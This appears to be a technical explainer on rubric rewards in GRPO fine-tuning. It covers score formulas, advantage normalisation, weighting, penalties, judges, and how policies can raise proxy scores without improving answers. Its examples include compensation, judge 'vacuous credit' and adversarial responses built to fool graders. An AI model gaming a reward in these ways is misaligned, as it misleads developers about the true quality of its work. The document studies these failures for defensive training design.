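# Rubric-based rewards in GRPO fine-tuning of language models: what they measure and where proxy rewards mislead

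## What a rubric reward is and how GRPO learns from it

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then fine-tune it, or train it further, to do particular kinds of work well. Reinforcement learning is one way to fine-tune a model. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. In this setting, the model is called the policy because training changes its probability distribution over possible responses.

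GRPO has worked best where a program can do the scoring, for example by checking a maths answer against a key or running code against tests. Medical advice and research summaries have no answer key. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning quality among the things an open-ended answer has to get right at once. String matching can't separate good answers from bad on all of these.

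A rubric turns that kind of judgement into a number. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt, each specifying one dimension of quality. In practice, a criterion is usually a single checkable statement. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose method later work uses as a baseline, gives an example from its medical training data. The prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The seven criteria include applying the right formula, recommending about 150 mEq, and explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

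A second language model, the training judge, reads each response and decides which criteria it meets. The rubric score is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The verdict $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. With positive weights, the score lies between 0 and 1. Developers write the criteria and choose the weights in different ways, but most add up the verdicts this way.

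### Proxy rewards, reward hacking and over-optimisation

The target is what the designer wants, such as sound medical advice. Training has no access to the target, so it raises the rubric score, a proxy reward that stands in for it. This score can misrepresent the target because the rubric may leave out part of what makes an answer good, or the judge may misread the criteria it includes. Mahmoud and colleagues write that rubric rewards "remain proxy objectives" and that the policy learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) distinguishes mathematics and code, where answers can be checked exactly, from nearly all other fields, where the reward is a proxy.

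Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) first defined it formally and illustrated it with a cleaning robot. The owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values them equally, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 and has a true value of 2. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as they do here. The definition requires only that such a pair exists, so a hackable proxy may still do no harm in a given training run.

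Papers also disagree about how bad the outcome must be to count as hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* requires the true objective to fall while the trained reward rises. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the policy to end up with less true reward than a base policy. The broad sense is more useful for rubrics, because a policy that gains points while its answers stay equally good has also learned something unwanted.

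Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use "over-optimisation" to mean optimising a proxy so far that the true objective suffers. They connect it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more strictly, as a regime in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. Typically, the two rise together at first, then true reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising, so someone who watches only the proxy will not see the decline.

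### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model to do mathematics. Researchers have since used it for open-ended tasks, and it is the most common optimiser in Shan and Shao's table of rubric-guided methods.

For each prompt, the policy generates a group of $G$ responses. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Rubric training tends to use fewer. Gunjal and colleagues used 16, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) used 8. Cost is a plausible reason. The rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data average 7.5 criteria, so checking each criterion separately for 16 responses takes about 120 verdicts per prompt. Their judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite expense as one reason weak judges remain common.

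Once every response has a reward, GRPO computes its advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO grades each response against the others in its group. A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with larger advantages in either direction producing stronger updates. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards has side effects when a reward has several weighted parts.

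In standard GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, so the update gives the sentence that earned the points no more weight than the sentence beside it.

The update itself comes with a brake. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the current policy assigns to a token, divided by the probability that the policy assigned to it when it wrote the response. For each token, GRPO maximises

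$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ inside the stated range. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. A token in a favoured response then stops contributing once it has become 1.2 times as likely as it was, and a token in a disfavoured response stops once it has dropped to 0.8 times. This matters when the developer makes several updates from one batch of responses. Both that paper and *DeepSeekMath* make only one update per batch, and at that point $\rho$ is still 1, so the clip should have next to nothing to do.

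An optional penalty limits how far the policy drifts over the whole run. It is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, between the policy and a reference model, usually the model from which training started. *DeepSeekMath* and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* both set the penalty's coefficient to 0.04. Other rubric work omits the penalty, including *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear whether omitting it is risky. Gao and colleagues, who worked with an older algorithm and learned reward models, found that the penalty acted much like stopping the run early, because it did not improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model. They also warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

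GRPO is a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Both need a baseline, an estimate of how much reward to expect, to tell a good response from an ordinary one. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network trained alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* gives two objections to the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and compute that training needs. It is also hard to make accurate at every token, because language-model rewards usually arrive only at the last one. GRPO drops the value model and instead uses the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt. If the prompt is hard and all the responses score low, the average is low too, and any response that scores above it still gets a positive advantage.

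### Four responses to one patient

Suppose a patient describes some symptoms and asks what they mean, and the rubric has four criteria: the response gives the correct diagnosis (weight 1.0), lists warning signs (0.7), uses plain language (0.3) and gives no false reassurance (0.9). Gunjal and colleagues use these weights for criteria they label essential, important, optional and pitfall, respectively. As in their rubrics, a response receives the pitfall weight when it avoids the fault. The policy writes four responses.

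| Response | Diagnosis (1.0) | Warning signs (0.7) | Plain language (0.3) | No false reassurance (0.9) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.90 | +1.27 |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | 0.45 | −0.27 |
| C | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.66 | +0.44 |
| D | no | no | yes | no | 0.10 | −1.45 |

The weights add up to 2.9. Response A's score is 2.6 / 2.9, or about 0.90, and the other scores are calculated the same way. The group's mean is about 0.53 and its standard deviation about 0.29, so A's advantage is (0.90 − 0.53) / 0.29, or roughly 1.27 using unrounded values.

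GRPO correctly reinforces A and discourages D, but it also reinforces C, which misses the diagnosis, and discourages B, which gets it right. Because C's advantage applies to all its tokens, whatever C wrote in place of the correct diagnosis becomes more likely, along with its useful list of warning signs.

B names the right condition but then falsely reassures the patient, so some designers would be glad if training made it less likely. But for a designer who cares most about the diagnosis, the proxy ranks B and C in the wrong order. This is the same problem as in the cleaning robot example, with criteria in place of rooms.

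C outranks B because the reward adds up the weighted criteria. C loses 1.0 for the diagnosis but gains 1.6 from two criteria that B fails, each of which has a lower weight than the diagnosis. With these weights, one important and one optional criterion together equal one essential criterion, so plain language plus warning signs counts as much as a correct diagnosis. Raising the diagnosis weight helps, but C outranks B until that weight passes 1.6 and keeps a positive advantage in this group until it passes 1.75. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics have between 7 and 20 items, which gives a policy many more chances to gain reward from minor criteria.

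*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this effect compensation. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed under real clinical rubrics. Deleting the critical recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points out of 100, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Mentioning an extra concrete item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. An answer could therefore omit the critical recommendation, add a medical term and score higher. The paper promotes a rival way of combining criteria, which is a reason for some caution, but the test is simple and the gap is large.

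It is sometimes fine for a high score on one criterion to make up for a low score on another. In creative writing, for example, a designer may be happy for vivid imagery to make up for a slack ending. Compensation does harm when the other criteria only matter if one essential criterion is met. Yu and colleagues object that a plain weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory", and they set the reward to zero whenever a response fails an essential criterion. If we apply that rule to the table, with the diagnosis as the only essential criterion and without the rescaling step they also use, C's reward falls to 0 along with D's. The advantages become about +1.51 for A, +0.30 for B and −0.90 for each of C and D. B's advantage is now positive and C's is negative, the reverse of before, because the reward changed and GRPO did not.

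A response's advantage also depends on the rest of its group. Replacing D with a second response as good as A lowers C's advantage under the original weighted sum from +0.44 to −0.37, though C's text and score stay the same. So GRPO can correct the mistake later if the policy learns to write responses like A. If the policy seldom gets the diagnosis right, a response like C will often be the best in its group. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes the related argument that a correct triage decision and a reminder to stay hydrated may receive the same reward, even though the model can already produce the reminder with almost no effort.

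All of this assumes that the judge reads the responses correctly. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which the judge marks a criterion as met although the response leaves out the required information. Suppose C says that several conditions could explain the symptoms, and the judge accepts this as the diagnosis. This one wrong verdict changes the updates for all four responses. C then gets a perfect score and the largest advantage in the group, about +1.08, while the correct response, A, drops to +0.79 although its text is the same, and B falls to −0.46.

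### A rubric with one criterion

When a rubric has a single criterion that a program can check, the score is either 1 or 0. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method behind much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning. Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of their formula, with one criterion of weight 1 and an exact match or a test run in place of the judge.

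Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, sorts the checks into matches against a known answer, code execution, and constraints such as a required format. He notes that people think such rewards are less prone to hacking than learned ones, though earlier work found hacking with constraint checks when the KL penalty was weak. He also shows that if the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, a correct response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and an incorrect one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The rarer outcome therefore gets the larger advantage in absolute value. At $p=0.25$, a correct response receives +1.73 and an incorrect one −0.58, while at $p=0.75$ they receive +0.58 and −1.73.

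Suppose a program could check the diagnosis, and the four responses were scored on that alone. Half of them are correct, so A and B each get an advantage of +1, while C and D get −1. A response can no longer make up for a missed diagnosis by meeting other criteria. But B now gets the same advantage as A despite its false reassurance.

A reward with two levels also gives the policy nothing to learn from if all four responses miss the diagnosis. Every reward is then 0, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero (0.0001 in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*), so every advantage is 0. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) presents partial credit as the solution, because a response can score higher by improving on one criterion without satisfying them all. The four weights in the table allow 14 different scores. Even if A and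 B had also got the diagnosis wrong, the full rubric would still have ranked the group, with C at the top.

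## How the criteria, weights and scores are put together

The four-criterion rubric for the patient was ready-made, but in practice someone has to write the criteria, pick the weights, decide how to treat faults and choose how to combine a judge's verdicts into one number. Most of these choices add expense or reduce accuracy, though one that looks important makes no difference to GRPO.

### Who writes the criteria

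HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, is the standard example of rubrics written by experts. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that OpenAI engaged 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria for it, or nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI built HealthBench to evaluate models, but researchers also train on it. For some of their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 of the conversations and held out another 1,000 for testing. Few developers can afford to hire 262 physicians, and Chen, Han and colleagues name cost as the main reason researchers turned to automatic methods.

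Gunjal and colleagues use a language model to write the rubrics. They give it a prompt and a reference answer and instruct it to produce 7 to 20 items. Each item is one sentence with a short title, a category label and a number for its importance. Items must be self-contained, so that a non-expert can apply them without looking anything up. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, for about 20,000 prompts in each field.

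In this method the reference answer takes the place of an expert, but some reference answers contain little information. For a science question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, the entire reference answer is one sentence giving ethanol as the answer. The rubric has seven criteria, so six must come from the wording of the question or from what o3-mini learned in training. One criterion gives 4 points for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" copied from the question. Still, the references seem to help. Policies trained on rubrics written with a reference did better than those trained on rubrics written without one, and about as well as those trained on the physicians' rubrics.

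Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, automate the process further and cover about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. A model drafts criteria after seeing the prompt, a sample response and a list of principles for good rubrics. The sample response is there because criteria written from the prompt alone tend to drift into generalities.
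2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produce drafts in parallel. A further prompt merges them, removing duplicates and settling conflicts.
3. A model compares two high-scoring responses and writes extra criteria for whatever makes an excellent answer exceptional. A check that code is correct might gain a stricter companion about handling an edge case in linear time.

The third stage adds harder criteria because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose responses all pass every criterion. On the hardened rubrics, even a large model, Qwen3-235B, averages only about 0.6. But the extra criteria come from responses that the draft rubrics already scored highly, so a quality that every draft missed is unlikely to be added at this stage. Li and colleagues set a guideline of 3 to 25 criteria, yet their writing and medical rubrics average more than 30. They sample 8 responses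 per prompt, so each prompt needs over 240 verdicts on average every time it is used in training.

As a compromise, a model can draft the rubric and an expert can correct it once. Chen and colleagues describe several versions of this approach. It seems a sensible way to spend a limited budget for experts, although someone still has to read every rubric.

### One rubric for all prompts, or one for each

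A developer could skip most of this work by using one rubric for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried this with four equally weighted criteria: the response is free of factual errors, answers every essential part of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. To apply the first criterion, the judge has to work out whether the facts are right. A prompt-specific rubric puts expert knowledge in the criteria, so the judge needs less of its own. For example, with the sodium bicarbonate rubric from the same paper, the judge looks for a recommendation of about 150 mEq, which even a small model can find.

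Training with the generic rubric produced a weaker policy, which the researchers attribute to the rubric omitting what each prompt required and where answers usually go wrong. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found an advantage for specific rubrics, in a test that involved no training. It compared human-written rubrics at different levels of detail by how often each kind favored a human-written response over a poor one. Rubrics written for the individual query were consistently more accurate. The poor responses came from a model given randomly chosen rubrics, so the test may be easier than separating two serious attempts at the same question.

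Shan and Shao place the two options at the ends of one scale, with rubrics for a whole field in between. Rubrics become harder to oversee towards the specific end. A team can debate four generic sentences, but nobody is going to read 110,000 rubrics, so a mistake like the one about "immulcifiers" can remain in the data unnoticed.

### Where the weights come from

Someone usually sets the initial weights by judgment. HealthBench gives each criterion a nonzero value between −10 and 10 points, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* uses a weight of 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones.

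Gunjal and colleagues have two sets of weights for the same rubric. The model that writes each criterion gives it a label and a number, from 1 to 5 for desirable properties and −1 or −2 for pitfalls. The researchers set the numbers aside and convert the labels into weights they chose by hand, the same values used earlier for the patient rubric.

The conversion changes how much each criterion counts toward the reward. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric, the six desirable criteria carry a total of 22 points and the one pitfall carries −1. Ignoring the sign, the pitfall accounts for 1/23 of the total, or about 4%. With the label values, it accounts for 0.9 of 5.3, or 17%, which is about four times as much. It is hard to say which weighting is better. In an ablation (a rerun with one component removed), dropping the labels did not hurt the trained policy, so the exact values may matter less than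 this difference suggests, at least in that setting.

Weights can also be adjusted by a program, but the two methods described here still depend on weights set beforehand. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* includes an experiment in which a small network starts from equal weights and adjusts them until the scores reproduce a reference ranking of responses. That ranking comes from the official 3-and-1 weights, which were set by hand. The network can succeed only by recovering those weights, so the experiment can't show whether they were right. A comparison method in *RuACT* (2026) starts from the weights that came with the rubric and multiplies each by up to 1.5. The boost is largest when half the responses in the current group meet the criterion and disappears when all or none do.

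### Faults and penalties

Most criteria reward a response for including something, and can be called presence criteria. A rubric also needs absence criteria, which a response meets by avoiding something, such as a false claim. The builder can phrase an absence criterion as a virtue ("avoids false reassurance") with a positive weight, or as a fault ("gives false reassurance") with a negative weight.

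Pitfalls phrased as virtues are easy to mix up with pitfalls phrased as faults. Gunjal and colleagues state that they phrase pitfalls as virtues, yet they instruct the rubric-writing model to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and give them a negative weight. The pitfall in the sodium bicarbonate example describes a fault, failing to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection, while the one in the boric acid example describes a virtue, not making a false assumption about solubility. If a builder applied the +0.9 weight to both as written, the first would reward the policy for leaving out a safety warning.

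Some rubrics keep negative weights. HealthBench adds the points for every criterion that applies, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive points, so a response with enough faults scores below zero. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this calculation in its study of HealthBench's mental-health conversations.

The alternative is to flip the negative criteria, as *RuACT* does: the verdict becomes one minus itself and the weight loses its minus sign. Without the group-based boost, the reward is then

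$$r_{\text{avoid}}=\frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\,c_j+\sum_{w_j<0}|w_j|\,(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the described property in the response, whether the property is good or bad. This score always lies between 0 and 1 because avoiding a fault earns its full weight.

The earlier patient rubric has weights of 10 for the diagnosis, 7 for warning signs, 3 for plain language and −9 for false reassurance. Response B gave the diagnosis in plain language but falsely reassured the patient. HealthBench's method gives it (10 + 3 − 9) / 20 = 0.20, while the formula above gives it (10 + 3 + 0) / 29 = 0.45, as in the earlier table. Response D, which offered only false reassurance, in plain language, gets −0.30 by the first method and 0.10 by the second. An empty response gets 0 by the first and 0.31 by the second, because the second awards 9 points for avoiding false reassurance.

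The second method looks far more lenient, but GRPO cannot tell the two apart. Write $W_+$ for the total of the positive weights and $W_-$ for the total size of the negative ones. Then

$$r_{\text{avoid}}=\frac{W_+\,r_{\text{HealthBench}}+W_-}{W_++W_-}$$

For a given prompt, $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the same for every response, so one score is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. GRPO removes both differences when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the four responses get advantages of +1.27, −0.27, +0.44 and −1.45 under either score. *MetaRubric* uses a third formula, which subtracts the weight of the flipped criteria and divides by the remaining weight, but this gives the same result as HealthBench's score.

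The equivalence no longer holds if the builder raises each response's negative score to zero. HealthBench applies this cutoff only to the average over all conversations. Applying it to every response would raise D's score from −0.30 to 0 and its advantage from −1.45 to −1.21, but lower B's advantage from −0.27 to −0.58. Once a response's score had reached zero, further faults would not lower it.

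*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) totals positive points and penalties separately, then divides each total by its own maximum. If a rubric has only one negative criterion, a response that commits that fault gets a penalty ratio of 1, whether the criterion is worth −1 or −10.

Li and colleagues solve the problem by removing penalties. Their policy scored 66.2 on HealthBench when trained on positive criteria alone and 63.2 when pitfalls were included. They suspect that their judge was bad at recognising faults, so the penalties mostly added noise. On a second medical benchmark the gap was only 1.1 points (75.3 against 74.2), and that comparison is less reliable because the paper elsewhere gives 79.5 for what looks like the same positive-only model. Gunjal and colleagues found no difference when they removed pitfalls. Neither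 result shows that penalties are useless, since the pitfalls may have been badly written or badly judged. Without penalties, an answer that meets every criterion and then adds a dangerous claim keeps its full score.

### From verdicts to one reward

All the scores so far use explicit aggregation, in which the judge evaluates each criterion and a program computes the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the response and the whole rubric, including labels such as "Essential", and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. They rescale this rating to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, because the judge determines how much each label counts.

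The third option is a gate, such as Yu and colleagues' rule in the patient example, which cancels the whole reward if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a paper on training models to describe images faithfully, uses a gate for faults instead, so a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the answer and for all the positive criteria. A builder who finds a reward of zero too harsh could cap it at a low value instead.

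These rules can give the same answer very different scores. Suppose an answer to the sodium bicarbonate question applies the formula, shows the calculation, uses the patient's data, interprets the base deficit, explains why doctors correct only part of it at first and warns about overcorrection. But it recommends 300 mEq, twice what the rubric specifies. It meets six of the seven criteria and fails one of the two essential ones.

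| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Explicit sum with label weights (4.3 / 5.3) | 0.81 |
| Implicit, if the judge gives 8 out of 10 | 0.78 |
| Implicit, if the judge gives 3 out of 10 | 0.22 |
| Cap of 0.40 after an essential failure | 0.40 |
| Gate on essential criteria | 0 |

The implicit ratings and the cap are invented, and the ratings are rescaled from 1–10 to 0–1. A judge that roughly counts criteria might well give an 8, while one that applies a pharmacist's priorities would give a 3. The instruction in Gunjal and colleagues' judge prompt to consider the criteria "holistically" permits either rating. A gate for pitfalls would have no effect here, because the answer avoids the only pitfall.

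The explicit sum fits poorly with the instructions for writing the rubric, which say that an answer missing an essential item is invalid. Such an answer can still receive a reward of 0.81, which gates are meant to prevent. The sum does let anyone check which criterion lowered a response's score. Implicit aggregation doesn't show this, and it has only ten possible values, so a group of 16 responses must contain ties. It nonetheless produced the better policies in Gunjal and colleagues' runs. They call fixed sums potentially "brittle" and leave the choice of method to practitioners.

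With a gate, however, a single verdict can decide whether an answer gets any reward. Yu and colleagues let their judge award 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion. Suppose the judge gives the 300 mEq answer half credit for the dose because it recommends a partial correction. One partly met essential criterion is allowed, so the answer passes the gate with a weighted score of 4.8 / 5.3, and that half credit raises the reward from 0 to 0.91.

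Their method also rescales the scores on each criterion within the group before applying the gate. This helps when the original scores are close together. For example, if a program measures how closely a transcription matches the original, a response with one mistake and another with ten may both score above 0.9, and their summed scores will barely differ. The method spreads the group's scores over 0 to 1 if it contains both passes and failures, over 0.5 to 1 if every response passes, and over 0 to 0.5 if every response fails, so that a response in an all-failing group can't get full credit. With a pass mark of 0.5, scores of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99 would become 0.50, 0.71 and 1.

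After rescaling, only the best response in the group has a full 1 on such a criterion, and all the others count as partly meeting it. Combined with the gate, this means a response that comes second on two essential criteria of this kind gets a reward of zero, even with raw scores of 0.95. This follows from the published formulas, but it may rarely happen in practice, since the rubrics average about three criteria and many checks are pass or fail.

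### Judges and programs

The usual way to obtain verdicts is to call the judge once per criterion, which keeps the verdicts independent but is expensive. Flathers and colleagues graded 20 models on 610 conversations with three judges. At HealthBench's average of nearly ten criteria, that comes to roughly 355,000 calls for one evaluation, without any training. Implicit aggregation needs only one call per response.

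A judge can also return its verdicts on all the criteria in one structured list, as Yu and colleagues' judge does, and the program can still add up the results explicitly. This takes fewer calls than judging each criterion separately, but the judge must assess more at once. Before any special training, their judge model got every criterion of a response right only 51.9% of the time, measured against labels voted on by several stronger models. Reinforcement learning on those labels raised this to 87.3%.

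Rubric designers must also decide how finely to score. Shan and Shao note that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, and they see descriptions of several quality levels as a compromise. Li and colleagues use yes-or-no scores because they find that these make training more stable.

Some criteria can be checked without a judge. Li and colleagues use rules to check features such as word count and format. Yu and colleagues use programs for a wider range of criteria in RLR³, their method for questions about images. Each criterion with a definite answer has a tag naming the program that will check it, with programs for text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and points or boxes in an image. A language model, called the extractor, copies the relevant value from the response, such as the time it gives for a clock in a photograph. The program then compares that value with the correct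 one. Criteria that call for interpretation go to a judge. In the data used to train their judge, about 61% of the criteria could be checked by a program.

The extractor never receives the correct value, and neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image. Otherwise a model might fill in the right answer when the response had not given it. The rubric writer is also not allowed to reduce a complicated judgement to a true-or-false value for the program to check, because the extractor would then be making the judgement.

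The researchers tested these precautions by creating 1,000 bad responses, 250 of each of four kinds, and counting how often the system wrongly gave credit. All the versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary responses.

| Wrongly credited | Full method | No program check | Extractor and judge see everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
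| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the system | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

The program check helps only when the correct value is hidden from the extractor. If the extractor can see it, the error rates are no better than with no program. Even with the value hidden, the gains are modest, and nearly a fifth of the adversarial responses still got through. In the full method, those responses fooled the program route 21.4% of the time and the judge route 13.7% of the time. The two routes handle different criteria, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the program route does show a weak point, because a language model still decides which values to compare, even though the comparison itself is exact.

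A criterion such as explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit has no value to extract, so the builder needs a good judge. Li and colleagues trained the same policy with four different judges. The policy scored 60.3 on HealthBench when trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 66.4 with a 235-billion-parameter one. The largest judge was several times slower than the others, so they settled on a 120-billion-parameter model, which gave 66.2. A weak judge can also overstate how much the policy has improved. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained against GPT-4o-mini, the scores it gave rose sharply, while those from a stronger panel of judges rose much less and levelled off.

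## Mathematical analysis of criterion weights inside GRPO

A rubric's weights set how much each criterion counts towards a response's score. GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group and rescales those differences before updating the policy. A criterion can therefore have much more or much less effect on training than its weight suggests.

### From stated weight to influence

Let $p_j$ be the share of responses in a group that meet criterion $j$, and let $W$ be the total of the weights. Subtracting the group's mean from a response's score leaves

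$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{1}{W}\sum_j w_j\,(c_{ij}-p_j)$$

If every response meets the criterion, $c_{ij}$ and $p_j$ are both 1, and if none does, both are 0. Either way the term is zero, so the criterion adds nothing to the advantage, however large its weight. *CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training general-purpose agents, derives the same result for GRPO's gradient, which is a weighted sum of one signal per criterion, all divided by a single standard deviation.

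A criterion's effect depends on how evenly it splits the group. If a fraction $p_j$ of the responses pass, the standard deviation of the yes-or-no verdicts is $s_j=\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$, which peaks at 0.5 when half the responses pass. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the variance of the scores is $\sum_j (w_j s_j)^2 / W^2$, so $w_j s_j$ measures each criterion's influence.

In a group of 16 responses, a criterion of weight 1.0 that only one response meets contributes 1.0 × 0.24 = 0.24, while a criterion of weight 0.7 that eight responses meet contributes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The criterion that Gunjal and colleagues would label "important" therefore has more influence than the one they would label "essential". But these figures are averages over the group. Before any rescaling, the one response that meets the rare criterion gains 0.94 from it, and the other fifteen lose 0.06 each.

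If the responses in a group differ on only one criterion, its weight cancels out of the advantages, because it multiplies both each reward's difference from the group mean and the standard deviation that divides it. Suppose every response to the patient from the earlier example gives the right diagnosis, lists the warning signs and avoids false reassurance, but half use jargon. Plain language has a weight of only 0.3, yet the advantages are as large as if half the responses had missed the diagnosis and nothing else had differed.

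Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how often all the responses in a group get the same verdict on a criterion. They sampled responses from two models to 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and a dataset of questions about images, and had a judge check every criterion. For 17–26% of the criteria, every response in the group passed, and for another 20–33%, none did. The weights humans assigned were essentially uncorrelated with how much the verdicts varied, and roughly half of the highest-weight criteria gave no signal.

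The paper describes this as 45–51% of the training pressure within each category going to criteria that cannot change the policy. With a plain weighted sum, deleting these criteria would leave every advantage unchanged, because their weight shrinks all the differences between scores by the same factor and GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores them. The more serious consequence is that the update depends entirely on the criteria on which the group's responses happen to differ, whether or not the designer thought them important.

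### Correlated and duplicate criteria

Verdicts on different criteria are often correlated. In general, a criterion's contribution to the group's standard deviation is $w_j s_j/W$ times its correlation with the total score. A criterion whose verdicts correlate positively with those of many others therefore has more influence than $w_j s_j$ alone would give it, and one whose verdicts correlate negatively with them has less.

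Two uncorrelated criteria of weight 0.7, each met by half the group, together contribute a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.35^2+0.35^2}$, or about 0.49. If they are duplicates, they act as a single criterion of weight 1.4 and contribute 0.70. Removing repeated wording solves only part of this problem. In the sodium bicarbonate example, a response that recommends about 150 mEq has probably also applied the right formula, so the two criteria will tend to be met or missed together even though their requirements differ.

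Conflicting criteria can cancel each other out in the total score. If a rubric gives equal weight to brevity and thoroughness, and every response achieves exactly one of them, all the scores are equal and give GRPO no training signal for either criterion.

### Near-ties and the standard deviation

Scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.97 give the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1: −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the absolute size of the differences between scores. The small constant in the denominator barely changes this, since a value of 0.0001 lowers the top advantage in the first group only from 1.73 to 1.71.

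A gap of 0.02 may be entirely judge error, and GRPO still turns it into a full-sized update. This can happen even with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose 16 responses all meet 20 equally weighted criteria, but the judge wrongly fails one response on one criterion. That response scores 0.95 and gets an advantage of −3.87, the most negative value possible in a group of 16. Random errors should largely cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for one style of opening, will not. The problem should grow as the policy improves and more groups come close to a perfect score.

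The variant Dr. GRPO addresses this by subtracting the mean and skipping the division. The response that scored 0.97 then gets only +0.015, while a lone success among three failures gets +0.75. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) works out the general effect for a reward of 0 or 1. The push towards a group's successes is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and to $p(1-p)$ without it. In a group of 16, the push without the division is about 4.3 times as large for eight successes as for one, compared with 2.1 times under standard GRPO. Dr. GRPO therefore reduces the effect of near-ties but makes the model learn less from a rare success on a hard prompt.

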